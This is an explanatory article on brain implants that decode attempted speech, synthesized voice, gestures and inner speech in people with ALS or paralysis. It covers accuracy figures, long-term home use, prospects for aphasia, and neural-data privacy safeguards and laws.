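Speech implants already turn brain activity into words without using signals from neurons for grammar or meaning. Their electrodes lie in or on the areas that control the mouth and throat, and a decoder works out which sounds the person is trying to make. This suits people who have lost their speech through paralysis, because their language and thinking can remain intact, as *Generalizable spelling using a speech neuroprosthesis* points out. One user with ALS "knows exactly what he wants to say", Sergey Stavisky of the University of California, Davis, says in NASW's *Scientists gave a man with ALS his voice back*. The man's brain issues the commands for speech, but they don't reach his muscles.

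### From attempted speech to text

In 2023, surgeons at UC Davis placed four 64-electrode Utah arrays in the left precentral gyrus of Casey Harrell, a man with ALS whose speech is very hard to understand. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes how the implant system turns his brain activity into sentences.

Harrell tries to speak, with or without making a sound. Every 20 milliseconds, the computer records how often the voltage at each of the 256 electrodes crossed a threshold and how strong the signal was in the frequency band that contains spikes. It doesn't sort the spikes by neuron.

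A neural network converts these 512 numbers into probabilities for the 39 speech sounds of American English and for silence. It makes a new estimate every 80 milliseconds, or about 13 times per word at Harrell's average speed. Language models then search for the most likely sequence of words from a vocabulary of more than 125,000.

An invented example shows why the language models matter. Suppose Harrell tries to say "She put on her coat". Speakers make "k" and "g" in nearly the same way, and the network gives "g" a probability of 0.6 and "k" only 0.4. After "She put on her", however, the language model gives "coat" a probability of 0.02 and "goat" 0.0001. Multiplying the two probabilities gives

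goat: 0.6 × 0.0001 = 0.00006

coat: 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008.

"Coat" scores more than 100 times higher than "goat", although the sounds alone pointed to "goat". But mistakes tend to look like ordinary English. Harrell rated the sentence "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as only mostly correct, yet a listener could not tell from the grammar that it contained a mistake.

Words appear on the screen about a fifth of a second after he tries to say them. When he finishes a sentence, the computer goes over it again and a large language model ranks the candidate sentences. This takes a median of 1.8 seconds with the newest decoder, and more than five seconds for sentences of 20 words or longer. A synthetic voice modelled on Harrell's voice before his illness can then read the sentence aloud.

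### Two years of use at home

Harrell used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, producing 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words per minute. Before, he had managed 6.8 words per minute through people trained to understand him and 6.3 with a head-controlled mouse. The implant is about eight times as fast, but less than half the speed of ordinary conversation.

For the first 280 days, a member of the research team had to be present. Harrell's carers then learned to connect the equipment, which takes about 20 minutes, and he used it on 364 of the next 397 days. He also moved a computer cursor by imagining hand movements, and kept a full-time job.

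UC Davis Health's *Brain-computer interface enables independent, accurate communication for man living with ALS* (2026) reports that over 99% of words were correct in tests where Harrell tried to say sentences shown on a screen. It also reports that he rated 92% of sentences in everyday use as at least mostly correct. That 92% includes the 13% of sentences that he corrected himself, according to NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026). Only 53.3% of sentences were exactly right straight away.

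Part of the gap is simple arithmetic. Harrell came to prefer silent speech because it tired him less, and in prompted tests of silent speech, mostly with an older decoder, the system got 96.5% of words right. His sentences averaged 10.7 words. If errors were independent, the share of perfect sentences would be

0.965^10.7 ≈ 0.68.

The remaining difference between 68% and 53% is probably due to conversation itself. Card and colleagues found that accuracy depended on fatigue, speaking speed, sentence length and topic, and Harrell often ran several sentences together.

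*An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, which describes the system's first months, reports that it needed only 30 minutes of attempted speech to reach 99.6% accuracy with a 50-word vocabulary. On the second day, after 1.4 more hours of training, it reached 90.2% accuracy with a 125,000-word vocabulary.

All these results come from one man. Wires through his skin connect his implant to four computers on a cart, which he can't take out of the house. A device without these wires is now in early trials. Paradromics (2026), a company in Texas, announced in September that a Michigan woman with motor neuron disease had used its fully implanted device to answer open-ended questions and talk to her grandchildren by phone.

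### A voice within milliseconds

Text is a poor substitute for a voice in some ways. A user who has to finish a sentence before anyone hears it can't easily interrupt, and the text doesn't show which word the synthetic voice should stress. *An instantaneous voice-synthesis neuroprosthesis* (2025) described a UC Davis system that turns brain activity directly into sound, again with 256 electrodes in a man with ALS. He could change his tone to ask a question and stress the words he chose, according to Scientific American's *Brain Implant Lets Man with ALS Speak and Sing*, and he completed a simple singing task with three notes.

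In November 2026, the same university reported further progress at the Society for Neuroscience conference. The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026) describes a 46-year-old man whose brain signals became intelligible speech and a 58-year-old trained singer who sang a musical scale. According to a summary that the newspaper labels as AI-generated, the delay was 10 milliseconds and 94% of words were intelligible. The 94% figure came from a reanalysis, and outside experts still want to see real-time tests.

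The main advance is in how much listeners can understand, not in speed. Listeners understood only about 60% of the words from the 2025 system. Its delay was already less than 10 milliseconds, according to *Full‐Stack Architectures for Intelligent Brain‐Computer Interfaces*.

Speed makes accuracy harder. A text decoder can use the rest of the sentence to choose between "coat" and "goat", but a voice decoder with a delay of 10 milliseconds has already produced the first consonant by then. The voice decoder does, however, let the user hum, sing or say a name that is in no dictionary.

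University of California's *Brain2voice 2.0* describes a newer decoder from the same group. The decoder simultaneously predicts the acoustic properties of the voice, codes for short pieces of sound, and speech sounds such as "k". A separate program turns the predicted acoustics into audio. The university says the result is at least eight times as intelligible as earlier approaches. This could refer to errors, because if listeners already understood 60% of words, they couldn't understand eight times as many. Going from 60% to 94% would reduce the share of misunderstood words from 40% to 6%, nearly a sevenfold drop.

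### Speech and gesture together

In *Simultaneous speech and gesture decoding for multimodal communication in paralysis*, Brosler, Liu and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, San Francisco, used a grid of electrodes on the surface of the brain. Three people with paralysis took part, and two of them controlled a full-body avatar on a screen. Their gestures moved the avatar, and their speech appeared as text below it.

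The vocabulary was small. One participant, who has ALS, had ten phrases and ten gestures. When the participant attempted one of each at the same time, the live decoders identified the phrase 70% of the time and the gesture 66% of the time, compared with about 9% by guessing. If the errors were independent, both would be right in about 46% of attempts (0.70 × 0.66). For the other participant, who had had a brainstem stroke, live decoding of gestures attempted without a phrase was 61.7% accurate.

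The more useful finding for future implants is that a change in training can make decoders less likely to confuse speech with gestures. Decoders that had learned the two separately often reacted to the wrong one. For example, the speech decoder might produce a phrase when a participant attempted only a gesture. The median rate of such false alarms was 31% for the participant with ALS and 76% for the other. It fell to zero for both after Brosler and colleagues trained each decoder to treat the other kind of behaviour as rest.

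They also found that decoders missed many attempts at speaking and gesturing together unless the training data included them. So a decoder can fail when the same person does the same thing in a slightly different situation. The group will soon test a wireless, fully implanted version, according to NIH's *Neuroprosthesis for paralysis enables simultaneous speech and body language* (2026).

### What the June recordings would need

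The June 2026 study from Massachusetts General Hospital differed from these systems in the brain areas it recorded from, the condition its participants had, and its purpose.

| Study | Participants | What the electrodes recorded | What the decoder predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| UC Davis, home use | One man with ALS | Unsorted spikes in the speech motor area | Any of 125,000 words |
| UC Davis, voice | A man and a woman with ALS | Activity in the speech motor area | The sound of the voice |
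| UCSF, avatar | Two people with paralysis | Combined activity at the brain's surface | Up to ten phrases and ten gestures |
| Massachusetts General Hospital, June 2026 | Eight people with epilepsy who could speak | Single neurons in the frontotemporal cortex | Properties of words |

Harrell has produced nearly two million words with his implant, about 187 times as many as the eight participants in the June study combined.

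An implant needs signals that last for years. Encouragingly, more than 90% of the electrodes on each of Harrell's arrays still picked up at least two spikes per second after 19 months. Card and colleagues also compared the pattern of speech-related activity across each array on different days. On three of the four arrays, patterns recorded more than 18 months apart had a cosine similarity above 0.6.

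Small electrode shifts may disrupt a decoder more if it relies on language neurons than if it relies on the motor area. If an electrode in the motor area loses one cell and picks up its neighbour, the new signal may still be useful for the same speech sounds. In the June study, grammar neurons could sit right next to meaning neurons. A tiny shift could then replace a signal about nouns with one about food, and the decoder would have to learn what the new signal represented. Harrell's decoder keeps learning in the background from sentences he has just produced. A decoder for language neurons could do the same, but only if it was already accurate enough to provide reliable examples.

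The decoding would also have to work in real time. The June team had a transcript showing when each word began, but an implant would have to detect that a word was coming and decide which firing belonged to it rather than to the words before and after. The lead of about a second makes this harder in one respect, because the signals for a word arrive while the person is still saying earlier ones.

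The small number of recorded neurons is another obstacle. The June study recorded an average of only 41 neurons per session, while Harrell's system uses 256 electrodes, most of which pick up useful activity. Surgeons would probably have to place several new arrays in the language areas, and each one adds to the risk of the operation.

Finally, researchers would have to test the method in people who can't speak. They could show a participant "My sister sold her old car", ask them to try to say it, and take the grammatical labels from the text on the screen. But some of the neural activity might come from reading the sentence rather than trying to say it. If decoders trained on gestures alone can fail when speech is added, a decoder trained on fluent speakers may well fail in someone who has not spoken for years.

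Data from other people might still reduce the training each patient needs. Duke University School of Medicine's *A new path for brain-to-speech tech* (2026) describes a speech decoder that needed as little as five minutes of a new patient's recordings, because the researchers had aligned them with recordings from others. They recorded from fine electrode grids on the surface of the brain during awake surgery. It is an open question whether the same alignment would work with a few dozen scattered neurons.

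### What word properties could add to a decoder

Even a good signal about grammar might not help much, because a language model can already predict a lot of grammar from the preceding words. After "My sister sold her old", nearly every plausible next word is a noun. A neuron that fires more before nouns would only confirm what the model already predicts.

Information about meaning is more promising, especially when words sound alike. Suppose a user says "I saw a goat". The sounds don't distinguish "goat" from "coat", and the language model considers "coat" twice as likely. If the neurons' firing is four times as likely before an animal word as before an object word, the odds in favour of "goat" become

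1/2 × 4 = 2.

"Goat" is now twice as likely as "coat". A signal that favoured animals by less than two to one would not have changed the choice.

The hospital's 2024 study of listening gives a rough idea of how often such help might come. Its decoder put 36% of words in the correct group out of nine. If its mistakes were spread evenly over the other eight groups, each would receive 8% of the words. For "goat", the decoder would then choose animals 36% of the time and objects 8% of the time, so it would favor the right word 4.5 times as often as the wrong one. In the other 56% of cases it would choose an unrelated group, which wouldn't help decide between the two words.

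That estimate is probably too high, because the 36% came from people who were listening, and from neurons pooled across patients. An implant that already gets 99% of prompted words right has little room to improve, but there is more room in free conversation, where nearly half of Harrell's sentences contained an error at first.

### People with aphasia

Language neurons might matter most for people with aphasia, whom present implants can't help. Aphasia is a loss of language, usually after a stroke damages the brain's language areas. Some people with aphasia can move their mouths normally but can't find the word "car", or say "truck" or a meaningless word instead. Others produce the right nouns but can't join them into a sentence.

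A decoder of mouth movements would be of little use here. If a person means "car" but their brain sends the commands for "truck", the implant will at best print "truck". A decoder of meaning might do better if the person's neurons still represent the idea of a car. It could detect that the intended word was related to vehicles and offer "car", "truck" and "bus" on a screen. The person might then be able to choose the right one, since many people with aphasia can recognise a word that they can't produce.

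There is no good evidence yet that these neurons remain usable. The UC Davis and UCSF participants had lost the use of muscles, and the June team chose sites where language worked normally. A stroke may have killed the cells that an implant would need. Or it may have spared them but cut the connections between them, in which case meaning neurons could still fire normally without leading to a word. The two kinds of damage can produce similar symptoms, but only the second would leave many neurons that an implant could use.

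The language neurons that the June team found in the right hemisphere offer some hope for people with damage to the left, but nobody knows whether these weaker responses are enough on their own. Recording single neurons in people who have both epilepsy and aphasia would be a first step. Researchers could show them pictures and compare neuron firing before correct and incorrect names. If neurons for vehicles fired before "truck" and "car", and also when the person could say nothing, the meaning would have survived even though the person couldn't find the word.

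Accuracy would also be harder to check. Harrell reads each decoded sentence, rates it and can correct it. Aphasia often affects reading and understanding too, so a user might not notice that the implant had produced a fluent sentence they never intended. A language model increases this risk because it is good at turning weak evidence into plausible English.

### Inner speech and private thoughts

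In announcing the June results, NIH suggested that brain activity might one day be used to infer "speech-related thoughts". For a person who can't move at all, an implant that followed silent thoughts could be easier to use than one that requires tiring attempts to speak, but the phrase also suggests mind reading to other people.

The June study gives little evidence about whether its findings apply to unspoken thoughts, because every word the team labelled was one that the patient went on to say aloud. The firing before each word might reflect a thought or, equally, a decision to speak. To separate the two, researchers could ask people to prepare a sentence and then signal them not to say it. The findings would apply to unspoken thoughts only if the neurons still carried the grammar and meaning of the unsaid words.

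Researchers have tested inner speech more directly in the motor areas. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025), including Williams, recorded from four people with severe paralysis. When participants silently imagined sentences the researchers had given them, a decoder with a 125,000-word vocabulary got up to 74% of the words right. At that rate, a six-word sentence would be entirely correct about one time in six (0.74⁶ ≈ 0.16).

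The patterns for inner speech resembled those for attempted speech but were weaker. This fits brain scans showing that the two activate many of the same areas. Cohen and Zhang (2026), in *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas*, asked eight people to repeat syllables in a soft or loud inner voice and found more activity in speech motor areas when the inner voice was louder.

The resemblance creates a risk that an implant built for attempted speech will pick up something the user meant to keep private. Kunz and colleagues found signs of this when they gave participants tasks such as counting shapes on a screen, without telling them to use inner speech. They could decode some of the numbers participants were apparently saying to themselves. This falls well short of reading free thought, because the researchers knew what kind of words to look for.

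The team tested two safeguards. The first was to train the attempted-speech decoder to treat inner speech as silence. The second, meant for people who want to use inner speech, kept the decoder locked until the user imagined an unusual password, "chitty chitty bang bang". The decoder recognised the password more than 98% of the time.

The first safeguard depends on activity in the motor areas differing between trying to speak and merely thinking the words. Activity in language areas may not differ as clearly, since a person has to choose and arrange words in both cases. An implant that used grammar and meaning neurons might therefore need a password, or a second set of electrodes in the motor areas to confirm that the user wanted to speak.

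Legal protection for neural data is uneven. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information derived from it. Colorado and California added neural data to their consumer privacy laws in 2024, but those laws mainly concern companies that sell products to the public. Clinical trials come under research and medical rules, which rely largely on the participant's informed consent. UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025.

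Harrell can switch on a privacy mode that stops the system from saving his data. Otherwise, the researchers keep the recordings and use them to train later decoders. Consent is harder to define for stored recordings than for a live conversation, because researchers with a better decoder may eventually find things in them that nobody could detect when the participant agreed.
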